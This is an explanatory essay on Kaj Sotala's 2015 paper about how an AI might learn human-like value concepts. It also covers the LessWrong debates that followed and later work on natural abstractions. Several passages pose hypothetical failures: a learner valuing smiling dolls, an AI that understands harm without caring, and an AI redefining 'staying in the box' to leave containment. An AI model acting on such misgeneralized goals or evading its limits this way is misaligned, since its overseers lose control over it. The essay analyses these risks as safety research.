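# Kaj Sotala's "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI" and human-like value concepts

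## The problem before 2015: giving a machine concepts that nobody can define

Kaj Sotala, an AI safety researcher, wrote "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI" for a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas, in January 2015. The workshop was part of the annual conference of the AAAI, a scientific association for AI research. The paper is about how a machine could come to share people's value concepts, which are the concepts they use to express what they value, such as well-being, rights and harm. A concept, such as "dog" or "promise", is a mental or machine representation that groups situations or things together and that its owner applies to new cases. Sotala suggested that a machine might learn value concepts close to the human ones if it formed its concepts by mechanisms like the brain's. By then researchers had found reasons to distrust the two more obvious methods, writing the concepts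 down and teaching them by example.

A machine may need value concepts even for a task that looks purely technical. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Nate Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources for the research or kidnapping people to test drugs on. Whoever gave it would object to both, in words like theft, consent and harm. Programmers can give a factory arm a list of forbidden movements because they know in advance nearly everything it can do, but a system that finds plans its programmers never imagined needs some way to sort those plans roughly as people would. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, reproduces Sotala's summary of a later research grant, in which he reasons that an AI has to understand human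 values to respect them, and needs concepts similar to ours to understand them.

### Why definitions fail

The traditional way to specify a concept is to define it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) begins its survey of conceptual structure with the classical theory, on which a concept consists of simpler concepts that state necessary and sufficient conditions. For "bachelor", the stock example, being unmarried and being a man are each necessary, and together they are sufficient. If "well-being" could be defined in the same way, a programmer would only have to identify the simpler concepts and write a test for each.

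Few concepts can be broken down that way. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases that meet this definition and that hardly anyone would call knowledge. Philosophers still haven't agreed on a replacement. Psychologists object separately that definitions don't explain why people judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and classify them as fruit more quickly, since both meet the definition of fruit equally well.

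Prototype theory, a rival from the second half of the twentieth century, drops the strict conditions and says that a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of the properties associated with it. The members need not all share any one property and may have only what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance. This suits fuzzy concepts better, but a programmer cannot simply replace the definition with a checklist. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog, however many raccoon features it has. Value concepts seem to work similarly. A heavily drugged person may smile, report contentment and show every usual sign of well-being, and many observers would still deny that the person is doing well.

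Moral theories have as poor a record as definitions of knowledge. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) consider what would happen if an enormously powerful machine took such a theory literally as its goal. A machine that maximizes pleasure might fill its surroundings with tiny digital minds, each running the same pleasant experience in a loop. One that minimizes human suffering could kill everybody painlessly. They think a rule against harming humans fares no better, because somebody has to settle what counts as harm and who counts as human, and defining harm as pain in the nervous system runs into the same trouble as the definition of pleasure. These thought experiments rely heavily on the assumption that the machine pursues one goal without limit. But "harm" is ambiguous even without that assumption, and a less powerful system with a bad definition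 would also misclassify cases, though it would do less damage.

Sotala accepted that value concepts have no classical definition. The first version of his abstract, which he posted under the title *My new paper: Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, described well-being and rights as concepts "that cannot be rigorously defined" and then called for a way to specify them accurately. One reader objected that this required the impossible. Another compared the distinction to teaching somebody about the moon by describing it very precisely or by pointing at it. Sotala confirmed that he had meant roughly this. A rigorous definition would be a set of necessary and sufficient criteria, whereas specifying a concept could also mean building a system that can learn it.

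### Value learning and its critics

In value learning, an AI learns what people value instead of having those values programmed in. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) formalized this idea. Its "value learners" start without knowing their utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are. They learn it from whatever their designers have specified as evidence.

Nobody can write a formal criterion for a cat in a video by hand, as Soares points out, but a system trained on labelled examples can recognize one. Perhaps trainers could label outcomes as good or bad in the same way and let the machine find the pattern.

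The pessimists doubted this, partly because of the nature of human values. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that these values are complex and that people cannot reliably report them. In one experiment they cite, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then sometimes handed over the other photograph by sleight of hand. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Neuroscience does not provide a simple list of values to copy from the brain either. Habit and goal-directed planning each produce their own valuations, and the value a brain assigns to an object can depend on whether the person feels that they own it. Soares, following Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds that value may be fragile, meaning that a machine that got one component wrong, such as respect for freedom, could destroy nearly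 everything worth having.

The other part of the pessimists' case is about generalization, or how a learner applies a concept to cases unlike those it learned from. A machine can fit every example and still generalize wrongly. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate this with a story from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The army trained a neural network to tell photographs of a forest with half-hidden tanks from photographs of the same forest without them. The network did well, even on photographs held back from training, but failed on a new batch. One set had been taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. Soares tells the same story with the weather reversed and calls it a parable, and it is safer to treat it that way than as a report of an experiment.

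With values the mistake could be much harder to notice. Suppose the training set gives high ratings to real happy people and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. Soares suggests that the simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are of great value. A machine that acted on this rule might build animatronic dolls that imitate happiness. No example contradicts the rule, because hardly anyone would think to include a doll with a low rating. Testing on held-back examples does not help much either, because the trainers probably forgot the same cases there.

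The worry remains, although AI systems have changed since then. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls it the "value generalization problem" and gives the example of someone who would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. An AI that infers values from behaviour would have to predict this aversion from the little it has observed. The proposed remedy is a richer model of how some values serve as means to others, so that evidence about one value is also evidence about the rest.

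Muehlhauser and Helm concluded that a goal system has to be explicit to be safe. But they had found fault with every explicit goal they examined, so they turned to theories on which the machine would pursue what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Soares was more willing to work on learning, but he objected that a machine could understand an intention without being motivated by it, a problem that better concepts would not solve. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable to promote reproduction, and they still use contraceptives. A machine could likewise have an excellent concept of harm and still do harm, so shared concepts can be at most part of what makes an AI safe.

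### The number game

People usually draw the intended lesson from a few examples. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom accepted this in 2012 but doubted that a machine would do the same. Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, reports their argument that people generalize in similar ways partly because they share a genetic design, which an AI would probably lack. An inherited disposition to return favours helps a child learn to share, but a machine given the same feedback might form a different concept.

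Tenenbaum's number experiment in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* shows how much learners bring to the examples they see. He asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, showed them one or more accepted numbers, and asked how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others. Given only 16, they were unsure, rating 8 a little likelier than 9, and 17 likelier than 87. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave the powers of two a probability near 1 and everything else a probability near 0. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, they accepted nearby numbers but grew doubtful about those more than two or three outside the range of the examples.

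The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit "powers of two", but they also fit "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80". Tenenbaum explains the preference for "powers of two" with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the plausibility of a hypothesis before the examples are seen (its prior) by the probability of the examples if the hypothesis is true (its likelihood). If the examples are random draws from the concept, each draw has a probability of 1/|h| under a hypothesis h with |h| members, and n draws have a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ. If h leaves out any of the examples, its likelihood is zero. Small hypotheses that contain all the examples therefore have the highest likelihoods, and their lead over larger ones grows with each further example that fits. If the program accepted every even number, it would be an unlikely coincidence for four random draws all to be powers of two.

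The range contains fifty even numbers and, leaving out 1, six powers of two. The arithmetic for the four examples runs as follows.

| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood of 2, 8, 16 and 64 | Compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers from 1 to 100 | 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 77,000 times lower |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | about 4,800 times lower |
| Powers of two | 6 | 1 in 1,296 | – |
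| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | about 2 times higher |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 1 in 256 | about 5 times higher |

With equal priors, "powers of two" beats "even numbers" after four examples by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. After one example the lead is only about 8 to 1, which is partly why people hesitate over 16 alone. But the size principle also favors rules narrower than the one people choose. "Powers of two except 32" fits about twice as well as "powers of two", by (6/5)⁴, and a list of just the four examples, which would exclude every new case, fits better still. Only the prior rules out such hypotheses. *Bayesian Concept Learning*, university course notes based on a 2012 textbook by Kevin Murphy, assigns "powers of two except 32" a very low prior by hand and acknowledges that the ranking is hard to justify and rests on subjective criteria.

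A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalization over others that fit the same examples. In this model the bias lies in the priors and in the choice of hypotheses to consider, and Tenenbaum had to supply both. He used 5,083 hypotheses of two kinds: mathematical properties, such as being prime or a multiple of ten, and intervals, such as the numbers from 16 to 23. They did not include "powers of two except 32." He chose these two kinds because an analysis of people's similarity judgments for the digits 0 to 9 had found the same two. The model accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the subjects' ratings, against 74 per cent for a model of similarity alone and 47 per cent for one of rules alone. The fit was good, but the model started from hypotheses patterned on human judgment.

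In the number game, a trainer who suspects the exception can easily correct a wrong bias by showing the learner 32. The trainer of a value learner would first have to think of the missing case, and the smiling doll is the kind of case people fail to think of. So the same examples are not enough to give a machine the same value concepts as a person. The machine also has to share the person's inductive bias, or come close enough to it on the cases the examples leave open.

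### Concepts as regions in a space

Few concepts have rules as exact as those of arithmetic. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed a geometrical model for the rest. In his model, the axes of a conceptual space are qualities such as hue or weight. Each thing is a point, the distance between two points measures how different the things are, and a concept is a region. Colour is the standard example, and Douven and Gärdenfors describe colour space as three-dimensional in *What Are Natural Concepts?*. Hue runs in a circle from yellow through green, blue, violet, red and orange back to yellow. Brightness runs along a vertical axis from black to white, and saturation, the intensity of a colour, is the distance from that axis. "Blue" is a region in this space, and a learner who has seen some blue things can classify a new shade by where it falls.

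Here too, the examples fit more than one concept. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the concept "grue", which covers green things examined before a certain future date and blue things not examined before then. Every green thing examined so far fits "grue" just as well as it fits "green". To exclude such oddities, Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts cover convex regions, so if two shades are blue, every shade between them is blue too. Douven and Gärdenfors add requirements of good design, for instance that a set of concepts should not overload memory and should be learnable from a few examples. Like the prior in the number game, such requirements can narrow the choice among concepts in a conceptual space that fit the same examples.

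The axes matter as much as the regions, because they determine which new cases lie close to the old ones. Researchers usually infer the axes from people's ratings of how similar things are. Douven and Gärdenfors report that people's ratings of colours largely agree, and that scientists have traced the shape of the colour space to the rods and cones of the retina and the early stages of vision. This gives the doubt raised by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom a literal basis, because a machine with different sensors could study the same samples of blue and draw the boundary somewhere else. Concepts also depend on culture and context. Cultures differ widely in how many colour concepts they have, and an avocado is a fruit in biology but a vegetable in cooking. The model can represent the avocado's two classifications by giving the axes different weights in each context.

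The axes of well-being would be much less clear than those of colour, and Sotala later raised the further question of what happens to a concept when its space gains a dimension. Soares wanted a machine that could notice which dimensions its examples leave open and ask people about them. He thought one way to approach this was to study how humans learn concepts from sparse data, and he referred readers to later work by Tenenbaum and to Sotala's forthcoming paper on that subject.

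## The 2015 paper: copying the way people form concepts

The paper Soares had in mind was "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI", in which Sotala proposed giving AI the human inductive bias by copying the source of that bias, which is how the brain forms concepts. Its abstract gives the argument in a few sentences, which amount to four premises and a conclusion.

1. A sophisticated autonomous AI may need to base its behaviour on fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights.
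2. Nobody can give these concepts an explicit formal definition, but an AI won't behave as people want unless somebody finds a way to instill them.
3. The human brain generates its concepts with a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms.
4. An AI that used similar criteria to generate its own concepts could learn concepts similar to human ones.
5. Conclusion: it might be feasible to build an AI that learns human-like concepts, value concepts included.

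Sotala states the part about definitions outright but hedges nearly everything else. He says that an AI may need such concepts, that some evidence suggests the brain uses few rules, and that a machine with similar rules could end up with similar concepts. These tentative steps support no more than a modest conclusion, and he claims only that the approach "might be feasible."

Sotala distinguishes between defining a concept and specifying it. Building a system that can learn the concept is enough to specify it, so the second premise doesn't require the impossible. One reader of the draft pointed to a Google neural network that learned to recognize cats in 2012 without being told what a cat was. In the final abstract, Sotala avoided the confusion by replacing "specify" with "instill".

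Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, gave a more formal reason for starting with concepts. A person's values depend on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a machine that ignores those concepts when it infers values from behaviour can get the values systematically wrong.

### How much there is to copy

The proposal depends mostly on the claim about the brain, because if people formed concepts in thousands of unrelated ways, nobody could hope to copy them all.

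A short list of learning rules wouldn't be enough, because a learner also needs hypotheses to choose from. In the number game, Tenenbaum had to supply those himself. Whatever produces them in people would also have to be compact enough to copy.

Gärdenfors later sketched how learning might produce some of these dimensions. He proposed two processes behind concept learning, and argued that children keep separating their conceptual space into further dimensions, which lets them attend to colour or size by itself. On this view, a designer wouldn't have to build in every dimension. He offers the proposal as a research programme and doesn't claim to have worked out the details.

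A few months after the workshop, Sotala debated how many mechanisms there are in the comments on his April 2015 post on the discussion site LessWrong. The commenter jacob_cannell argued that the cortex starts out with random connections and uses the same general algorithms to learn everything from vision to physics. Sotala thought the evidence for this was good, but he also saw reasonable evidence for specialized modules, especially for understanding other people, an ability that is impaired to varying degrees in people on the autistic spectrum. He added that even a single algorithm would have settings that evolution had partly tuned to the tasks our ancestors faced.

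jacob_cannell replied that specialized abilities emerge from learning without any dedicated module. Evolution has only a tiny amount of code to work with, he argued, so it can fix little more than the rough number of brain modules, their sizes, the main connections between them and a few types of repeating circuit. If he is right, an AI's builders need a short plan and a great deal of suitable experience. If Sotala is right they also need the evolved settings, and the ones for dealing with other people are probably those that matter most to concepts like harm and fairness.

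### The four challenges

Sotala's first abstract described the difficulties as "possible complications". A reader of the preprint objected that the paper treated them as core problems, and in the final abstract Sotala called them "major challenges". Sotala named four: the embodied nature of human thought, evolutionary vestiges, the social nature of concepts, and the need to compare human and machine representations.

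Human thought is embodied: it depends on having a particular body with its own senses and needs. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites an example from research on rats. They usually dislike an intensely salty taste, but when their bodies run short of salt, they come to want and like that same taste. A machine that never runs short of anything has no such need to shape its concept of something good to eat, and the same could be true of comfort, exhaustion or pain. In the April comments, Sotala allowed that a similar enough starting set of concepts might require "a very human-like design including a humanoid body", and he called that a problem. That requirement would certainly exclude most of the AI systems that anyone was building.

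Evolutionary vestiges are traits the brain keeps because they were useful to our ancestors. Sotala retells a story from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's research that shows how they can affect a moral concept. An adult brother and sister decide to sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people say at once that this was wrong. Asked why, they mention things like birth defects, which the story rules out. Sotala suggests that the judgment may come from something like the Westermarck effect, a hypothesized aversion to sex with the people one grew up with. A machine that learned from people's stated reasons would conclude that the siblings did nothing wrong. One that learned from their verdicts might get this case right, but without the aversion behind those verdicts it could easily get the next one wrong. Its designers would also have to decide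 whether it should share the aversion at all.

The social nature of concepts poses a different problem, which would affect even a perfect copy of the brain's mechanisms. Sotala cites Haidt's account of Orissa, in India, where rules of purity and pollution organize space. Foreigners and dogs may come near the entrance of a temple, worshippers who have bathed may enter the courtyard, and only the Brahmin priest may enter the inner sanctum. Children who grow up following such rules may later find ideas like sacredness and asceticism self-evident. Sotala argues that someone who must behave differently in each zone needs concepts that connect the right behaviour with the right degree of purity, and then easily learns new concepts with the same structure. This fits his view that concepts form by general mechanisms. It also means that a child with much the same brain who grows up in Helsinki acquires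 different concepts, so a machine with human mechanisms would need a human upbringing too, and somebody would have to choose which one.

Comparing representations is hard even if everything else has gone well. A brain holds a concept as a pattern of neural activity and a computer holds it as numbers, so nobody can tell by looking whether the two match. Behaviour is a poor guide, because a learner that values smiling dolls gives the expected answers until it encounters one. Sotala's most concrete suggestions in the April post are about this problem.

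### Similar concepts without similar brains

Sotala's post, "Producing similar AI-human concept spaces", begins with a hypothesis he describes as closely related to the idea in his paper. For a given task and kind of data, there may be one best way to organize the data, and learners may tend to find it. John Wentworth later developed this convergence claim into the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it is true, an AI could arrive at human-like concepts through mechanisms quite unlike the brain's, and its builders would have much less to copy.

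His main illustration was the word embedding, which assigns each word a vector, a long list of numbers that marks a point in a space of very many dimensions. Nobody chooses the positions by hand. Researchers train a network on a task such as telling valid sentences from invalid ones, and the training moves the words around until the network does the task well. Some relations between words then turn out to correspond to directions in the space. The step from "man" to "woman", for instance, is roughly the step from "king" to "queen":

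vector("king") − vector("man") + vector("woman") ≈ vector("queen")

According to Sotala, a dimension for gender is useful because the network has to accept a sentence in which the king sits on *his* throne and reject one in which he sits on *her* throne.

Two further results impressed him more. Researchers had trained English and Mandarin embeddings in one shared space, requiring known translations to lie close together. Words that nobody had paired also ended up near their translations, as if the two languages had a similar shape. A group at Stanford then placed pictures in a space of word vectors. They trained their system on eight classes of image, and it put pictures from two further classes in roughly the right area, so that pictures of cats would land near the words for cats although it had never seen a cat. A group at Google did something similar with 1,000 classes.

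None of these systems imitated the brain. But as Sotala pointed out, their makers had built the word spaces from human language to predict human sentences, so the results unsurprisingly sort the world as people do. He called this a fair criticism and claimed only that the results were "mildly suggestive" of a narrower idea, that an AI trained on human feedback would build a similar conceptual space. If operators tell an AI which actions count as leaving its box, their answers reflect a certain way of thinking about boxes, which the AI could learn.

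That possibility is useful, but it differs from the convergence claim because in the feedback case the human structure comes from the human teachers. Evidence for convergence would have to come from learners that divide up the world in the same way without such help, and word vectors cannot provide it.

### A test borrowed from brain scanning

To find out whether an AI's concepts resemble ours, Sotala turned to multivariate cross-classification, a method from neuroscience. Suppose neuroscientists want to know whether seeing a banana and touching one have something in common in the brain. They scan people who are looking at pictures of apples and bananas, and train a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to tell the two patterns of brain activity apart. Then they scan the same people while they touch the fruit and run the classifier on the new scans. The classifier was trained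 only on scans of people looking at fruit, so if it does better than chance on the touch scans, the two kinds of activity must share something.

In 2011, Shinkareva and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them tools and dwellings, both as written words and as line drawings. A classifier trained on the activity that drawings evoked could sort the activity that words evoked, and the reverse also worked. They then tested each participant's drawing scans with a classifier trained on everyone else's word scans. For 8 of the 12 participants, it passed a statistical threshold that chance alone would pass about one time in twenty. Chance would produce fewer than one such success among 12 people on average, so Sotala had good grounds for inferring that people of similar background have relatively similar conceptual spaces. But the classifier missed the threshold for a third of the participants,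 and the study tested concepts like hammers and houses, which are much easier to agree about than harm.

Sotala's proposed test for an AI combines this method with the English–Mandarin result. Researchers would record a person's brain activity and the AI's internal activity for the same range of concepts, then place both in a shared space. If the two geometries are similar, the person's activity for "cat" should map to the AI's representation of "cat". The more often this works, the more similar the two systems of concepts are.

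He also suggested training for the similarity directly. While learning to make its predictions, the AI would also have to organize its concepts so that a classifier trained on human brain activity could pick out the right clusters inside it. This might produce more resemblance than the data alone would. Because the AI would be trained to pass this test, researchers would need other people's scans or other concepts to check the result. The test also covers only things that someone can think about in a scanner. Wynn and Sucholutsky (2023) later addressed the separate question of whether human-like representations help a machine learn values, and reported in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* that they do.

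Sotala received a grant to pursue the idea. According to Kumar, it was $20,000 for a literature review and experiments, with a particular interest in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

### Do good learners have to agree?

In the comments on the post, jacob_cannell thought Sotala had been too cautious about convergence. He argued that once the data, the goal and the limits on computation are fixed, there is only one optimal solution, though it may have many equivalent encodings. Real learners never reach the optimum, but fewer solutions are possible the closer they come to it, so two good learners should resemble each other.

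Sotala replied that the step from there to human concepts needs two more assumptions. The first is that the same organization is best for both biological cells and digital computers. He thought this was unlikely to be literally true, although designers could get around it by building a machine that wasn't fully optimized for digital hardware. The second is that the brain evolved something near the optimum, which he expected to vary by domain. People come close to the best possible estimate when they combine sight and touch to judge an object, but he expected the brain's representations to be much worse for abstract mathematics, which is recent in evolutionary terms.

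jacob_cannell had a good example for the first assumption. The part of the brain that first processes visual input breaks an image down with Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges of a certain width and angle. Most layered machine-vision systems learn similar filters in their first stage when they train on natural images. Here, at least, cells and computers have found much the same solution. On the second he answered that what counts is how well a learner does with the computing power it has, and that a cortex with general learning algorithms has no special handicap in mathematics.

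His general argument is weaker than the example. A problem can have several optimal solutions that are not encodings of one another, and solutions that score almost equally well can differ on cases outside the data, as "powers of two" and "powers of two except 32" do in the number game. Another commenter, torekp, pointed out that the argument holds only for a given goal, so it is of little use for building an AI unless somebody knows what the brain optimizes for and can give the machine the same target. Edges matter to almost any creature or machine that has to see, but it is much less obvious that every good learner would have a use for the human concept of dignity.

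### From concepts to goals

A commenter called Houshalter raised Soares's objection that an AI might understand the human concept of harm perfectly and not care. Sotala agreed that this could happen. His plan was to ground the AI's goals in its human-like concepts before anyone released it, and he described his post as "not a complete solution (or even a complete subsolution)".

jacob_cannell proposed to fill the gap with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works backwards from behaviour to the goals that would explain it. The AI would look for the utility function that best accounts for what people do, then pursue it with better predictions and longer plans than theirs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that nobody knew how to do this even under ideal conditions. Imagine unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every possible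 situation. He saw no method for getting from the table to what is good for that person.

People make mistakes, and the method has to separate these from their aims. Christiano doubted that the brain contains a distinct part that holds a utility function. A model that describes behaviour as rational choice plus noise would need a noise term about as complicated as the brain itself. If designers include a box labelled "utility function", training a learner to predict as accurately as possible won't necessarily make it put human values there. It could, for example, assign a reward of 1 to any action it predicts the person would take. This would fit the data well, including the person's errors, without showing what the person wanted.

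When jacob_cannell wrote out a simple model, he saw the difficulty in his own equations. The value of taking action *a* in state *s* is, in slightly tidied form:

Q(s, a) = Σ p(s, a, s′) × [R(s′) + g × V(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The term p is the model's probability that the action leads to s′, R is the reward there, V is the value of what can follow, and g discounts the future. Since the probabilities multiply the rewards, each can partly substitute for the other. The learner could set the reward to 1 everywhere and encode everything else in its model of the world. He suggested training the world model first, on observations that include no actions, and limiting its size to the estimated complexity of the cortex. He admitted that this wouldn't fully answer Christiano, and concluded that the approach, "if taken all the way", seems to require reverse engineering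 the brain, which is more demanding than Sotala's original proposal.

Christiano's objection is to extracting goals, and it mostly doesn't apply to learning concepts. He agreed that one could probably learn to predict how a person would answer if asked whether things seemed to be going well, and much of his own work relied on that kind of ability. An AI might therefore apply "going well" or "harm" much as people do, even if no one had worked out a human utility function.

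The commenter orthonormal expected a superhuman AI to classify ordinary suffering correctly, but worried about things that only advanced nanotechnology makes possible and ways of manipulating minds that no human mind can grasp. Human concepts leave much open in such cases, and searching for the best possible action may well lead an AI to exactly those cases. Sotala had what he called a low-confidence intuition that a properly engineered system would extend its values to new situations much as people do. He added that if present human values really leave the answer open, many different extensions may be equally good.

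Wei Dai, another participant in the site's debates about AI safety, joined the thread later and was harder to satisfy. He wrote that an AI has to know when it is unsure about values and ask, because a single confident mistake could be ruinous. But a machine that thinks far faster than people would be slowed down greatly by waiting for their answers, so developers in a race would be tempted to let it ask less. He also didn't know what his own values were for the strange worlds that advanced technology might create. To work that out he would have to do philosophy, and he wasn't sure that gradual progress in value learning would ever produce a machine that could do it for him.

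jacob_cannell suggested that many copies of an AI could learn from many people in parallel, and that developers could test human-level AIs in a simulated world, with perhaps medieval knowledge, where they wouldn't realize they were in a simulation. The designs that passed would have better evidence of their benevolence than any human being has. Wei Dai called safer than humans "a pretty low bar", since he considered most humans terribly unsafe, though he conceded that it might be the best outcome anyone could realistically hope for.

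## 2015 to 2021: do values shape concepts, or does the world?

A machine that had learned human concepts perfectly might still develop concepts beyond them. In a follow-up to his April 2015 post, Sotala asked what happens to old values when a learner's conceptual space grows from N dimensions to N+1. His example is set in the world of *Flatland*, a novel about beings who live on a plane. A rectangle on the plane marks a forbidden area, and then the inhabitants discover height. The forbidden area might extend upwards forever, or it might have a roof that they can walk across. The old rule is consistent with both possibilities, and more examples from the plane can't show which is right, because they all lie at height zero.

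American landowners faced a real version of this when aeroplanes arrived. The law had traditionally given them control of everything above their land, to "an indefinite extent, upwards". Sotala, drawing on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, recounts that Congress declared the airways public and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Otherwise, Justice Douglas wrote, every transcontinental flight would expose its operator to countless trespass suits, and "common sense revolts at the idea." Landowners kept control of the air they actually used, since the court still counted very low and frequent flights as taking something from them.

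Sotala guessed that people made the change because a plane flying high enough does the landowner no harm, flying would be nearly impossible if pilots needed permission from every owner along the route, and hardly anyone could have enforced a ban before radar. On this account, people revised the concept of ownership to fit what they wanted from ownership and from travel. A machine that had recorded only the preference "ownership extends upwards indefinitely", without the reasons for it, could not have done the same.

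### Concepts as tools for getting reward

Sotala bases his answer to the N+1 problem on an account of what concepts are for. He took this account from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from experience which actions bring rewards. The theory distinguishes a state's reward, which the agent gets there, from its value, which also counts the rewards the agent can expect afterwards.

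Suppose an animal gets a reward of 1 for eating in state s1, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. States s2, s3, s4 and s5 are each one step from s1, so each has a value of 0.9. A state five steps away has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Sotala would expect the animal to form one concept covering s2 to s5, something like "food within reach", and to place it closer to its concept of s1 than to its concept of the distant state. The four states need not look alike, because the concept groups them by what the animal can get from them.

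In Sotala's account, concepts depend on both the value of states and how easily one state leads to another. Value alone can't be enough, because food within reach and an escape route within reach might both have a value of 0.9, and an animal that didn't distinguish them would sometimes eat when it should run.

Sotala's evidence came from a DeepMind agent that had learned to play 29 of 49 Atari games at human level or better. The developers mapped its internal representations of situations in Space Invaders. Situations with similar values lay close together even when the screens looked different, and situations that looked similar but differed in value lay further apart. Sotala called this a primitive concept space. But the developers had trained the agent to estimate values, so this arrangement isn't very surprising. One reader doubted that the agent had any concept of a ship or an invader,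 and asked whether it could cope if the ship fired from the top of the screen instead of the bottom.

Sotala didn't think reward explained every concept. Young children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they learn to separate the two at about five whether or not anyone rewards them for it. People also form concepts out of curiosity. Another reader thought most concept formation was a simpler process, in which neurons that fire together become connected, and that only some of it served the rewards of the whole person.

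On this account, a learner that discovers a new dimension should redraw its old concepts to get the most of what it already values. For the child who discovers volume, this changes little except perhaps which glass of juice to choose. The landowners had more at stake, and Sotala assumed that some cared more about total control of their land than about other people's convenience. New experience can also change the value of a concept, as when someone opposes gay rights until their own child comes out.

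Sotala worried about an AI trained to stay in a box. Its trainers would explain "staying in the box" in terms of ordinary physics, but the AI might then learn quantum mechanics, in which location is no longer a fundamental notion. It could perhaps leave the box without breaking the rule as it now understood it. Sotala compared it with a physicist who learns the same theory but still doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because redefining "location" wouldn't prevent the pain of landing or the loss of evenings with friends. An AI would need a similar reason to keep caring about the box in the old sense, so Sotala wanted its rewards to remain tied to its old model of the world. He admitted that he had no rigorous way to arrange this.

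A commenter replied that the proposal moves the difficulty to the start, because designers would have to write the first reward function in terms of a young AI's poor model of the world, and that function would still have to give the right results once the system was superintelligent. Sotala agreed that this was "a key problem". He imagined giving the AI a childhood, possibly with a humanoid body at first, in which its abilities would grow slowly while people taught it what was good and bad. This assumes developers have enough time, and it would give the AI its programmers' values. He also considered training an AI to predict a vast set of human moral judgments. People's judgments conflict, but he thought the AI might learn to be sure only of the values nearly everyone shares. When the commenter asked how such predictions would become goals, Sotala said he hadn't really thought about that.

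### Values as concepts that carry feeling

Sotala developed the idea with his grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of AI. According to Kumar, one aim of the project was to investigate how much reinforcement learning affects the development of people's concepts and values. The project's 2016 paper, "Defining Human Values for Value Learners", argued that nobody had yet satisfactorily explained what a value learner is supposed to learn.

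Economists usually infer preferences from choices, and Sotala uses an experiment with small children to show how this can go wrong. The children could point at a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and they knew they would get the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the tray with five anyway. A system that relied on their choices would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

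Sotala proposed instead that human values are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards". The rewards lead people to value the concepts and the situations for their own sake. A child praised for sharing toys may eventually enjoy being generous even when nobody is watching. He suggested that the brain stores at least part of a concept's value as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with it.

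Affect does seem to spread the way value does in reinforcement learning. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then become anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest the zoo, and then about situations that lead to those. A reinforcement learner passes the value of a state back to the states that come before it, with the value shrinking at each step, as in the series 1, 0.9, 0.81. Feelings also change with circumstances, so a familiar street can seem threatening to someone walking there alone at night. These parallels make the proposal plausible, but they don't establish that affect and value are the same. People sometimes want things they don't like, and Sotala wrote that his decision to focus on liking was only a preliminary conjecture.

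A value learner built on this definition would find out what rewards a person, then map the person's concepts and the feeling attached to each. It would use these to estimate how rewarding the person would find life in a situation they had never considered, and how they would come to value it. This offers a procedure for the N+1 problem, but a risky one, because an AI could make almost any future rewarding by altering the person's brain. Sotala's safeguard was to have the AI judge its own actions by the person's existing values, which would presumably rule out such an alteration. But the safeguard depends on the person's present concept of manipulation, which new technology could change, as the aeroplane changed the concept of land ownership.

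The outcome might also depend on the order of the dilemmas. If thinking through one dilemma weakens an intuition, the person may judge the next one differently than if it had come first. Sotala saw this as useful flexibility, since an AI could help people with conflicting values move towards a set that most of them could accept. In its notice *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also welcomed the attention to change, because a learner could take a person's likely future preferences into account. Sotala judged that his definition was still too vague to make new predictions and didn't fully explain why people act against their own considered wishes.

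The 2016 paper makes the original proposal more demanding. If rewards help form concepts, a machine with the brain's learning rules but quite different rewards could still develop different concepts from humans.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A rival account gives most of the credit to the world. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, observed that people care about trees, cars and other people, and not directly about the particles these consist of. An AI that is to respect human values therefore needs some way to get from the particles to the trees. His hypothesis makes three claims:

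1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
2. These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
3. A wide variety of minds will learn and use approximately the same summaries.

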